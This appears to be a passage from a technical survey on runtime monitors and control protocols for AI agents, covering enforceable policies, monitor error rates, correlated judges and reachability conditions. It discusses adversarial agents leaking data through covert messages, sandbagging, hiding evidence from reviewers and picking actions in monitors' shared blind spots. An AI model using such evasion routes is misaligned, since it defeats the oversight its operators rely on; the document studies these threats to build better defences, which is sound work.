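Holding an action back is useful only if the action can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2003 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even by editing, if it must let each acceptable action through before it examines the next and the program could attempt any sequence of actions.

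Ray proves a related result for AI agents whose actions are irreversible. The monitor is a gate that must allow, block or replace each tool call before it takes effect. It must prevent every violation and leave compliant runs unchanged. A gate can enforce a policy in this way if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine whether the run so far is acceptable from its own memory and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The theorem assumes that those answers are correct, although in practice some may come from a fallible judge.

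One half of the proof is simple. If the policy meets both conditions, the gate can enforce it by tracking the run and refusing any action that would make the run unacceptable.

For the other half, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then some run violates it even though, at every point, the run could still have continued in a way that complied. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in a compliant run that began the same way. It must not interfere with that compliant run, so it has to allow the action. This holds at every step, so the gate allows the whole forbidden run.

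Ray's example is the policy that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide before it can see whether a confirmation will follow:

| Gate's decision | If a confirmation follows | If none ever follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment | The policy holds | The agent has broken the policy |
| Block the payment | The gate has interfered with a compliant run | The policy holds |

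A gate must allow or block a payment before it knows whether the agent will confirm it, and neither decision is right in both cases. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent confirmed it and then release both actions, so gates can enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. However, this works only if the payment can wait. If the confirmation is a receipt from the payee, it will never arrive while the monitor is holding the money.

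Letting the gate replace actions doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. If the gate replaces the payment with something different, it changes a compliant run, and if it substitutes an equivalent payment, it has to make the same decision again. Replacement can still make enforcement less disruptive, for instance by reducing an oversized transfer to the permitted amount. Having the gate decide at random doesn't enlarge the set either. Ray treats referral to a person as a form of replacement, but only by assuming that the person always supplies a safe action.

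A company could settle for a weaker policy, under which the gate blocks a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first. This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. At most one payment could then remain unconfirmed forever.

People also need to be able to check the policies they write. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no program can determine for every policy whether it would ever block anything. A program can do this for a more restricted language in which counters only go up, and that language can still express spending caps and quotas.

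A Simplex monitor, like the gate, usually has to decide on each command as it arrives, because a moving car can't wait a minute for its next steering command. A control protocol can sometimes delay the decision. For example, an agent can repair a separate copy of the billing software and keep working with that copy, while the company holds back the changes from customers until the tests and reviews are complete. For this kind of work, the monitor has much of an edit automaton's power, but it loses that power when the agent acts outside the copy, such as by sending an email or moving money.

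### Four harms from an adversarial agent

A forbidden transfer is the easiest harm to prevent, because a ban on it is a safety property. A daily limit is also a safety property, and the gate can enforce it with a running total for each recipient and a reliable clock.

Pandey and colleagues tested a guard of this kind on an agent that could disclose information from a calendar. Without a guard, the agent disclosed more in total than its user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all excessive disclosure and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. Blocking can even make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple checks in ordinary code raised the agent's success rate by blocking actions that would have corrupted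 its database and made the task impossible.

**A covert message**, like the one in the meeting example, is an information flow problem. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind. Any single offer could have come from an innocent agent that happened to choose that slot, so even a more capable monitor would risk a false alarm by flagging it.

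They also gave the example to nine language models, in 30 trials each. When the models reviewed one action at a time, eight approved every step, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials, compared with one trial of a harmless version. All nine reliably blocked an openly forbidden email. When the models could compare the two runs, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

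A stricter policy, such as Schneider's "no send after file read" rule, would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job, because the agent has to read the calendar before it can suggest a time. A less drastic method is to label private data and block any message that contains it, but this fails here because the message contains only a free slot. Pandey and colleagues suggest having the agent write the message in a separate run that has access only to the free and busy times, so that the reasons the user is busy can't affect the offer. This requires an extra run and gives up any benefit that the private information would have brought. These drawbacks are minor when arranging a meeting, but they would be much greater for an agent that had to explain a confidential contract to a supplier.

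**Deliberately poor work**, or sandbagging, is hard to identify because bad work may be the best the agent can do. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) classes sandbagging as a difference between two runs, but treats it only as an analogy and runs experiments on other behaviours.

In the main experiment, an assistant answered a request for a customer's personal details, and a language model monitor had to judge whether the answer came from another customer's records. Xu designed the test so that a single transcript contained no evidence either way, and the monitors scored about 50%, no better than chance. Telling them to imagine a second run didn't help. They scored 90% when Xu gave them a real second run, with the other customer's records changed, and a rule for comparing the answers. These models are well behind current ones, so a newer monitor might score higher with the second run, but no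 monitor could beat chance on this test from a single transcript.

Comparing runs is less promising against sandbagging by an adversarial agent. The operator would need a second run in which the agent did its best, but the agent could do equally poor work both times.

The company can instead require every billing change to pass a fixed set of tests before it takes effect. This policy is a safety property, and it applies whatever the agent's intentions. But it is only a partial substitute, because the agent could do just enough to pass, and the tests might reject a good repair that the people who wrote them hadn't anticipated. The method works best when the test covers everything that matters, as when software checks every step of a mathematical proof. Even then, the agent could falsely claim that it hadn't found a proof.

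A monitor can't block an omission because there is no action to block. Suppose the agent must report every security flaw it finds. If the policy sets no deadline, an agent that has reported nothing so far could still comply with its next action. The company could require the report within ten tool calls, after which the monitor would block every other action until the agent reported the flaw. The monitor could enforce this rule if it could detect when the agent had found a flaw, but the blocking might interrupt urgent work, and the agent could respond by doing nothing at all. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

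A monitor that can insert actions can sometimes supply a missing one. Ligatti and colleagues imagine a cable car passenger who boards without showing a ticket. The monitor inserts the act of showing it to the driver, which does no harm if the passenger shows it again later. A company's software could likewise run a nightly backup that the agent had skipped, since an extra backup is harmless, though an extra payment to a supplier would not be. Simplex handles the car's most important omission in much the same way, by having the fallback controller brake if the untrusted one doesn't. The method fails if only the agent has noticed a security flaw and it doesn't report it, because the monitor then has no report to insert and no reason to start counting tool calls.

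## What a monitor can know: hidden state and fallible judgement

The car's monitor needs to know the distance to the wall and the car's speed. Instruments measure both, and engineers can usually say how far off each reading might be. A monitor that reviews a change to billing software needs to determine whether the change is harmful, and no instrument measures that. Whether it is harmful depends on what the code does, how other programs use the results and perhaps what the agent plans to do next. The monitor has access to only part of this information.

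If the speedometer reads 20 m/s but could be wrong by 1 m/s, the monitor treats the car as doing 21 m/s. With checks every 0.1 s, it then switches at 30.5 m from the wall instead of 27.8 m. The uncertainty makes the monitor switch 2.7 m earlier but doesn't make the car less safe.

A code reviewer using the same method would approve only changes that are harmless in every situation it can't rule out. Almost any useful change would be harmful in at least one of them, so the reviewer would block nearly everything. Control protocols instead rely on a fallible judgement about which situation is more likely.

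### Two changes that look the same

Suppose the agent submits a change that sends payment records to a new server. The server might belong to an accounting firm that the company has just hired, or to a thief. The reviewer sees only the code, which is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who would approve the change 99% of the time if the server belonged to the firm would also approve it 99% of the time if it belonged to the thief.

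The partial observation theorem of Wan and colleagues covers both this case and cases where the evidence differs slightly. Let α be the probability that the monitor approves the change when it is harmful, and β the probability that it refuses the change when it is safe. Let δ be the largest difference, over all events the monitor could observe, between an event's probability when the change is harmful and its probability when the change is safe. If δ is 0, the evidence is the same in both situations, and if δ is 1, the monitor can always tell them apart.

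The proof has three steps:

1. If the change is safe, the monitor approves it with probability 1 − β.
2. The decision depends only on the evidence and perhaps a random choice by the monitor, so the probability of approval can differ between the two situations by at most δ.
3. If the change is harmful, the monitor therefore approves it with probability at least 1 − β − δ. So α ≥ 1 − β − δ, or

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

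If the evidence for both servers is identical, a reviewer that approves the thief's server only 1% of the time must refuse the accountants' server at least 99% of the time. If the agent's covering message gives enough of a clue to raise δ to 0.3, the reviewer must still refuse the accountants' server at least 69% of the time. Both error rates can be as low as 1% only if δ is at least 0.98. In classic Simplex the monitor knows the exact state, so δ is 1 for any two different states and the theorem imposes no limit.

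A reviewer can raise δ by gathering more evidence, such as looking up the server's owner, but only if the result could differ between the two situations. Wan and colleagues show that repeating the tests won't help if no available test can distinguish the two.

The company can also avoid having to tell the situations apart. It could rule out the harmful one in advance with a firewall that blocks every server not on an approved list. Or it could allow only an action that is safe in both situations, such as sending the new server fake records until someone confirms who owns it.

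An adversarial agent makes the problem harder because it writes much of the evidence. A careless agent might reveal a mistake through an odd description or a failed test, but an adversarial one has a reason to remove such clues and bring δ closer to 0. The hostile driver can't hide evidence from the car's monitor unless he can tamper with the sensors.

### Misses and false alarms

Most harmful actions differ from harmless ones in some visible way. A monitor typically gives each action a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

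The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that a monitor gets the lowest possible false alarm rate for any chosen miss rate by flagging the actions with the highest likelihood ratios. An action's likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed evidence if the action is harmful, divided by its probability if the action is harmless. As Ray points out, no combination of judges can do better with the same information.

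Ray measured how well 23 language model judges managed this trade-off on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might insert into an agent's inputs. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen violation scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless instruction 66.0% to 85.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

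Ray then set each judge's threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. With a target of at most 5% misses, all 23 judges had to block everything because the sample was too small. Ray's method needs at least 19 violations to certify any other threshold at 5%, and half of the 35 violations is fewer than that. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the margin of error extended to 26%, so the result didn't confirm that it had met the target.

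Stronger models have appeared since, and the judges had only the instructions, without any context. In a separate experiment, Ray gave three small models pairs of identical tool calls. One call in each pair followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. Nobody could tell the calls apart without knowing the source of the instruction. Given the source, the smallest model still did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the other two picked out the unauthorised call 56% and 97% of the time.

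### A review budget

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its staff have time to review 50. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. The rate would have to fall to 0.05% to keep false alerts to 50.

The effect on misses depends on the monitor's error curve. Ray uses a simulated judge whose scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful actions follow the same curve centred on 2.5. This judge would rank a harmful action above a harmless one 96% of the time, which is better than any of the 23 real judges managed on AgentDojo. Its error rates at four thresholds would be:

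| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43,000 | 1% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 43% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 79% |

With a budget of 50 reviews, nearly four in five harmful actions would get through. To reduce misses to 5% within the same budget, the centres of the two curves would have to be 4.9 standard deviations apart, almost twice as far as they are.

The organisation could keep the looser threshold and review a random 50 of the 1,000 alerts, but it would catch only about 3% of harmful actions, compared with 21% under the strict threshold. It could also hire more reviewers, but if one action in 10,000 were harmful and the false alarm rate were 1%, only about one alert in 175 would be genuine. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly.

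Another option is to block all 1,000 flagged actions without review. This would stop 57% of harmful actions but also interrupt a lot of useful work. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent would have a 13% chance of finishing a 200-action task without being blocked. Blocking can also change what an agent tries next.

The car's monitor also gives false alarms, sometimes braking when the driver was about to brake anyway. Nobody has to review them, and their only downside is some lost performance.

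### Whether more monitors help

Suppose two judges each miss 43% of harmful actions, and the protocol blocks an action if either judge flags it. The combined miss rate is 43% if they always miss the same actions, about 18% if their misses are independent, and zero if they never miss the same action. The individual miss rates therefore don't determine how much the second judge helps.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured this overlap for separately written programs, which engineers had hoped to combine by majority vote. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

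Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested only one problem and did not conclude that voting was useless.

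AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Some programs written in different languages by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

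Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed only 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently.

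Language models also share errors when they answer questions or judge other models' work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

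Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one statement followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model alone 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick out the right answer.

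Newer models still make many of the same errors as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Averaging the scores of three copies of Ray's simulated judge would cut the miss rate from 79% to 15% within the same 50 reviews if their errors were independent, but only to 62% if the random variation in their scores had a correlation of 0.56.

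A weaker monitor may add more independent information than another strong one, which is encouraging for control protocols that rely on weaker trusted models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong and weak judges. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weak judges were much less accurate. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong judges from different companies. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

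Monitors can also help by having different information. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* gives each reviewer of a cloud infrastructure change a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and access to particular records. Some reviewers can veto a change. In its developers' tests, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single reviewer approved 18.5%. That is strong evidence for a carefully designed panel, but the figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a reviewer is most likely to need information it doesn't have.

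### Errors that an adversary chooses

Ray's method for certifying a threshold assumes that the harmful actions the monitor will meet come from the same pool as those used to set the threshold. Accidental errors might meet this assumption, but actions an agent chooses in order to get past the monitor do not, which is how the billing monitor's average of 5% could become 41%. Ray also found that most of the judges tested on deliberately altered text missed more violations than they had on the original.

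Adding judges doesn't solve this problem if they make the same mistakes. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was still equivalent to about two independent judges on a randomly chosen item, but it wouldn't stop an agent that could pick from the 51. A tenth judge would help only with the items it got right, and the agent could choose one of the others.

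A low average correlation doesn't rule out such a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

The organisation can ask a red team to search for harmful actions that the monitor misses. But the worst miss rate the team finds is only a lower limit on the true worst case, because a more capable adversary might find actions that the monitor misses more often. The car's monitor relies on an upper limit, the largest possible error in the speedometer, so a hostile driver gains nothing by waiting until the reading is least accurate.

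## Why language model agents have no ready reachability condition

The car's monitor applies a reachability condition. It brakes unless the fallback could recover from every state the car might reach before the next check. If an office agent's monitor could apply such a condition, its operator wouldn't have to rely on a judge whose mistakes an adversary can look for.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write out such a test for systems built on language models. If the system is in state s and takes action a, its next state is f(s, a, ξ), where ξ stands for everything outside the system's control, such as the user's reply. An action is admissible if

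f(s, a, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ.

The car's switching condition has much the same form. But Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully knows f or the safe set for a real deployment. Their system approximates both, so it has no absolute formal guarantee.

To use a reachability condition, a designer needs six things:

1. a state that summarises everything in the past that matters for the future
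2. a model of how actions change that state
3. a failure set defined in terms of that state
4. known limits on the actions the untrusted component can take
5. checks that finish before the harm happens
6. a recovery from every state that the monitor allows.

A vehicle's physics and hardware supply most of what a reachability condition requires, but most of it is missing for an agent with a browser, an email account and a shell (a command line that can run any program).

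### State, model and failure set

Hobbs and colleagues predict a collision between two aircraft at the same height from eight numbers, which give each aircraft's position and velocity in two dimensions. The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's earlier paths because they don't affect the prediction.

Nobody has a list like that for an office agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) points out that a language model's natural state is its whole transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. This works only if, given those facts and the next action, nothing else in the transcript would help predict what happens next. Logs of past runs can show that a set of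 facts fails this requirement, but they can't prove that the set meets it.

Suppose the agent reads a supplier's password on Monday and logs in with it on Thursday. If the monitor's list has no entry for passwords, on Wednesday the monitor can't distinguish this agent from one that never saw the password. The state has to include what the agent has read, because reading can give it new abilities, whereas a driver's knowledge doesn't change what the car can physically do. *Agents as Software* (2026) treats what a monitor should remember as a research question. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observe that current agents don't explicitly represent state in their control flow, and describe adapting ideas such as Simplex to language-driven controllers as an open problem.

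The model is also incomplete. A car's next position follows from its speed and acceleration, and engineers can treat wind as a disturbance with a known maximum. Parts of an agent's environment are just as predictable. Baheri and Wei note that a file system responds to a delete command in the same way whoever sends it. But a colleague might approve a request from an agent that has been reliable for a month and question the same request from a new one, and Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. A web page can contain almost anything, including instructions to the agent, so this disturbance has no useful maximum. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, write that agents' environments "structurally violate" an assumption behind shielding methods that the designer knows how actions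 affect safety.

Even with a good model, the monitor needs a failure set it can check. A monitor can use the eight numbers to check whether the aircraft are less than 30 metres apart, but many harms from an agent depend on facts that no computer records. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) discusses agents in security tests, which may attack a simulated server but must not use the same attack on a real one. The network settings determine which servers the agent can reach, but they don't record which ones it may attack. People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine a program that harms Bob but not Alice, who therefore considers it safe. Alice and Bob might both approve another program because neither can see that it harms Eve.

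Some relevant facts become available only after the agent starts. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Its monitor can compare the plan with the caregiver's instructions before the robot leaves. But the monitor needs current information to detect that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can detect an imminent collision with a resident only while the robot is moving.

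A monitor may also need a measure of how close the system is to failure. The car's monitor allows for an inaccurate speedometer by braking a few metres earlier. Bensalem and colleagues report that nobody has an adequate measure of distance for the meanings language models work with. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing, so there is no obvious way to put a safety margin around "confidential" or "authorised".

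Writing specifications is hard for vehicles too, and Hobbs and colleagues quote a source that calls it arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. But once engineers have agreed on a distance such as 30 metres, a computer can check it.

### Actions, timing and recovery

A car's accelerator has infinitely many settings, but they come in order, so a monitor only has to handle the strongest. Shell commands can't be ordered this way, because deleting a file and publishing it are different harms, and a monitor that can handle one can't necessarily handle the other. An agent with a shell can also write and run new programs, so its list of possible actions grows as it works.

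Franco and Gershenson describe a simple agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will do harm, a monitor has to predict whether the harmless program will finish. No algorithm can do this for every program (the halting problem is undecidable), so no algorithm can predict for every agent whether it will run something dangerous. Fixed limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but it is then PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

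An agent's monitor can have more time to decide than a moving car's, because an email can usually wait. It loses this advantage if it approves a single command that starts a program, because the program may then take thousands of actions. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a time limit makes a program's compliance checkable. The paper also proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking a program that may run for an hour could take about an hour.

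A car can recover by braking to a standstill and staying there. Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can likewise halt safely from any state in which no harm has yet occurred. That is often true, but an agent that halts halfway through moving customer records between databases could leave some records in neither.

### Supplying what is missing

Engineers can build many of these missing pieces into the agent's environment, as they did for the car. A controller can request an acceleration of 100 m/s², and only the engine's design keeps the car from delivering it. Permissions can limit an agent's actions by replacing the shell with a few tools that have fixed options. A sandbox can restore a model of the environment if it contains only software whose behaviour engineers know. A monitor can also detect some harms without interpreting anybody's intentions, such as Baheri and Wei's examples of a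 deleted database and a wired payment. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses this approach, representing the agent's environment as a system of states and rejecting any action whose resulting state would break a fixed set of security rules.

This objection is correct, so the difficulty comes from the agent's tools rather than from language models as such. A language model that could only press the car's accelerator would be as easy to stop as any other driver.

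But restricting an agent's tools also restricts the work it can do. For example, an agent that can't reach a customer's server can't repair it. A written description of what an agent may do also has no effect on a running program until engineers translate it into identities, network routes and permissions, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* points out. For some jobs, this translation produces a usable reachability condition.

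### Confidential files and outgoing mail

Suppose an agent can read a company's files, write notes and send email, and has no other way to affect anything. Every file has a confidentiality level, and every recipient has a clearance. The company can then write the condition as follows:

- **State:** the highest level of anything the agent has read in this session, the level of each file and note, and the clearance of each recipient.
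- **Model:** reading a file raises the session to that file's level, unless the session is already at that level or higher. Anything the agent writes takes the session's current level, so a later session that reads the agent's notes inherits it.
- **Failure set:** every state in which somebody has received a message from a session whose level was above their clearance.
- **Switching condition:** send a message only if every recipient's clearance is at least as high as the session's level.
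- **Fallback:** leave the message unsent.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that tracks labels in much this way. The planner combines the labels of everything in the conversation and attaches the result to each tool call.

The safety proof is by induction, as for Simplex. At the start, the agent has sent nothing. Reading and writing files don't send anything, and the monitor allows a message only if the recipients have clearance for everything the session has read. The system therefore never enters the failure set. The monitor can do each check almost instantly, and it doesn't need a stopping distance because it can block a message at any point before it is sent.

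The proof covers a hostile agent because the condition doesn't depend on the message's content or on why the agent chose the recipient. The agent could paraphrase a secret, encrypt it or hide it in the first letter of each sentence, and the proof would still hold. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if a hidden instruction in it determines where an email goes. If a file contained such an instruction, the agent might write to the wrong person, but only to somebody with sufficient clearance.

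The condition depends on correct labels and a complete list of channels. If an employee labels a secret contract as public, the agent can send it to anyone. If the agent can create a forwarding rule, a confidential email that arrives next week could leave the company without another tool call, so the state would have to include the forwarding rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) represents this danger as a map of locations and channels. A record is in danger only if an open channel leads to a forbidden destination.

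The main drawback is that a session's level can only rise. An agent that reads one confidential contract in the morning can't email an outside supplier for the rest of the session, even to arrange lunch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless. Strict rules can also stop an agent from releasing selected information that the company wants to share.

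A more precise monitor would consider only the information that influenced a particular message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a language model an open challenge. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, explain that information can pass through an agent as a paraphrase, an influence on a decision, or a memory that resurfaces in a later session. If the monitor missed any of these, the proof would no longer hold. The company can keep the cruder condition and still get useful work done by using separate sessions for confidential files and outside correspondence.

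### A code commit

Now suppose the agent commits a change to a shared code library, which adds the change to the company's stored code. The monitor has complete information about the library's contents before and after the commit. But any harm happens only when a program runs the code, perhaps months later and on another organisation's computers.

For example, the agent might change how a function in a billing program rounds fractions of a penny. The billing program still works, but a payroll program in another department adds up thousands of rounded amounts and underpays people. The change is harmful only if some program like this uses the new version and receives the wrong kind of data. The agent could also write code that fetches its settings from a web address, so the harm would depend on what somebody publishes there next month.

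To define the failure set, the monitor would need a state that included all those programs, their data and the people who control them, which is in effect a model of the rest of the world. If it instead assumed the worst case for everything missing from that state, it would reject almost every useful change.

Complete information about the other programs wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that has unlimited time to read a program's code and an exact rule that the program must never open a certain safe. One program searches the even numbers above two for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It obeys the rule only if every such number is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. The program passed all of the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

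The general proof replaces the search with any computation that might never finish. If a gatekeeper's rulebook approved every safe program and no unsafe one, with machine-checkable evidence for each approval, those approvals would also identify every computation that never finishes, which no procedure can do. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see it open the safe.

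In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. A hostile agent could write difficult programs on purpose, but a gatekeeper can reject any program it can't show to be safe. It would then reject some safe programs without letting unsafe ones through.

The company therefore has to limit what it tries to check. It could automatically approve only narrow kinds of change, such as corrections to code comments, which computers ignore. It could also move the check to where the code runs. For example, it could run the billing program without network access and with a fixed limit on each charge. The company could then write a condition for that environment that would hold whatever code the agent had committed, but it would need a separate condition for the payroll program.

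*The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar point using Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do. No monitor can determine for every program whether its next action will break a policy, unless the monitor's designers restrict the programs it has to monitor.

### Impossible, unavailable or specific to one environment

A language model agent can still have a reachability condition, as the mail agent does. Pérez-Acle, and Franco and Gershenson, rule out a test that classifies every program or agent correctly, but Simplex doesn't need such a test. The car's monitor, for example, sometimes brakes when it doesn't need to. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper can still have a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper can then reject safe programs that the company doesn't need.

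The argument supports the weaker claim that no useful reachability condition is available that works for every agent with an unrestricted shell, browser and email account. Such an agent can commit code, and a condition covering that action alone would need a model of the rest of the world. This is not a proof. Somebody might still find a compact description of state that works for many office jobs, since the theorems don't rule one out.

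The best-supported claim is that engineers have to build a condition for each environment. *ADMITBench*, which tests language models' advice to industrial plants, illustrates the work involved. Each plant needs its own profile, with files describing the system, its safety case and its procedures. A verdict applies only to one version of one profile. The first release has profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

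Each vehicle needs its own model too, but engineers can often reuse the equations. If a new car has weaker brakes, they change one number in the formula for the switching distance. If they gave the mail agent a calendar, they would have to add invitations to the model, the failure set and the switching condition, because an invitation can carry text to an outsider.

They would also have to check how the agent interacts with others. Franco and Gershenson point out that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A second agent that can read confidential files but can't send email might be safe on its own. But if it passed unlabelled notes on them to the mail agent, the mail agent could send the contents to anyone without breaking its own condition.

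## Attempts to build reachability conditions for language model agents

Since September 2025, researchers have built reachability conditions for a few language model agents. One method describes the agent's situation with a few facts that an engineer chooses. Another trains a model to predict whether the agent can still avoid a bad outcome, and a third looks for signs of coming failure in a language model's internal activity. Only the first method has a bound that covers an adversarial model, and it requires an environment simple enough to fit in a small table.

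### A bound learned from logs

Baheri and Wei model the state of the agent's work as a short list of true-or-false facts and its actions as types of tool call, one of which is to halt and hand over to a person. The monitor has a table of the actions it permits in each state. Its designer wants to know the highest probability with which any agent restricted to those actions could cause irreversible harm within a set number of calls.

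The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm when the agent is in position s with k calls left. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 if the agent has halted. It is also 0 if no calls are left and no harm has happened. Otherwise,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a takes the agent from position s to position s′, and the sum runs over all the positions it might reach. Suppose one permitted call causes harm 2% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The risk is 2% with one call left, 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.96% with two, and about 18% with ten.

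The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the next call capture everything that helps to predict the next facts.
2. Harm is permanent.
3. The agent can halt safely at any point before harm happens.
4. The environment responds to every agent in the same way.

Nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier runs. They then replace the sum in the formula with its largest value under any probabilities consistent with the logs. This leaves a wide margin for error. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 uses of a call with two possible outcomes, and the table has 100 combinations of position and call. For 95% confidence in the whole table, the true chance of an outcome could differ from its share in the logs by up to about 3.2 percentage points. If one outcome is harm, the calculation must allow for a 3.2% risk on every call, even if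 the logs contain no harm. The risk over ten calls is then 28%, so a monitor with a 5% risk limit would have to forbid the call.

If the logs contain too few uses of a call, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on a list the engineer wrote beforehand. It can therefore account for a disaster that never appears in the logs, but the guarantee fails if the list omits a possible outcome.

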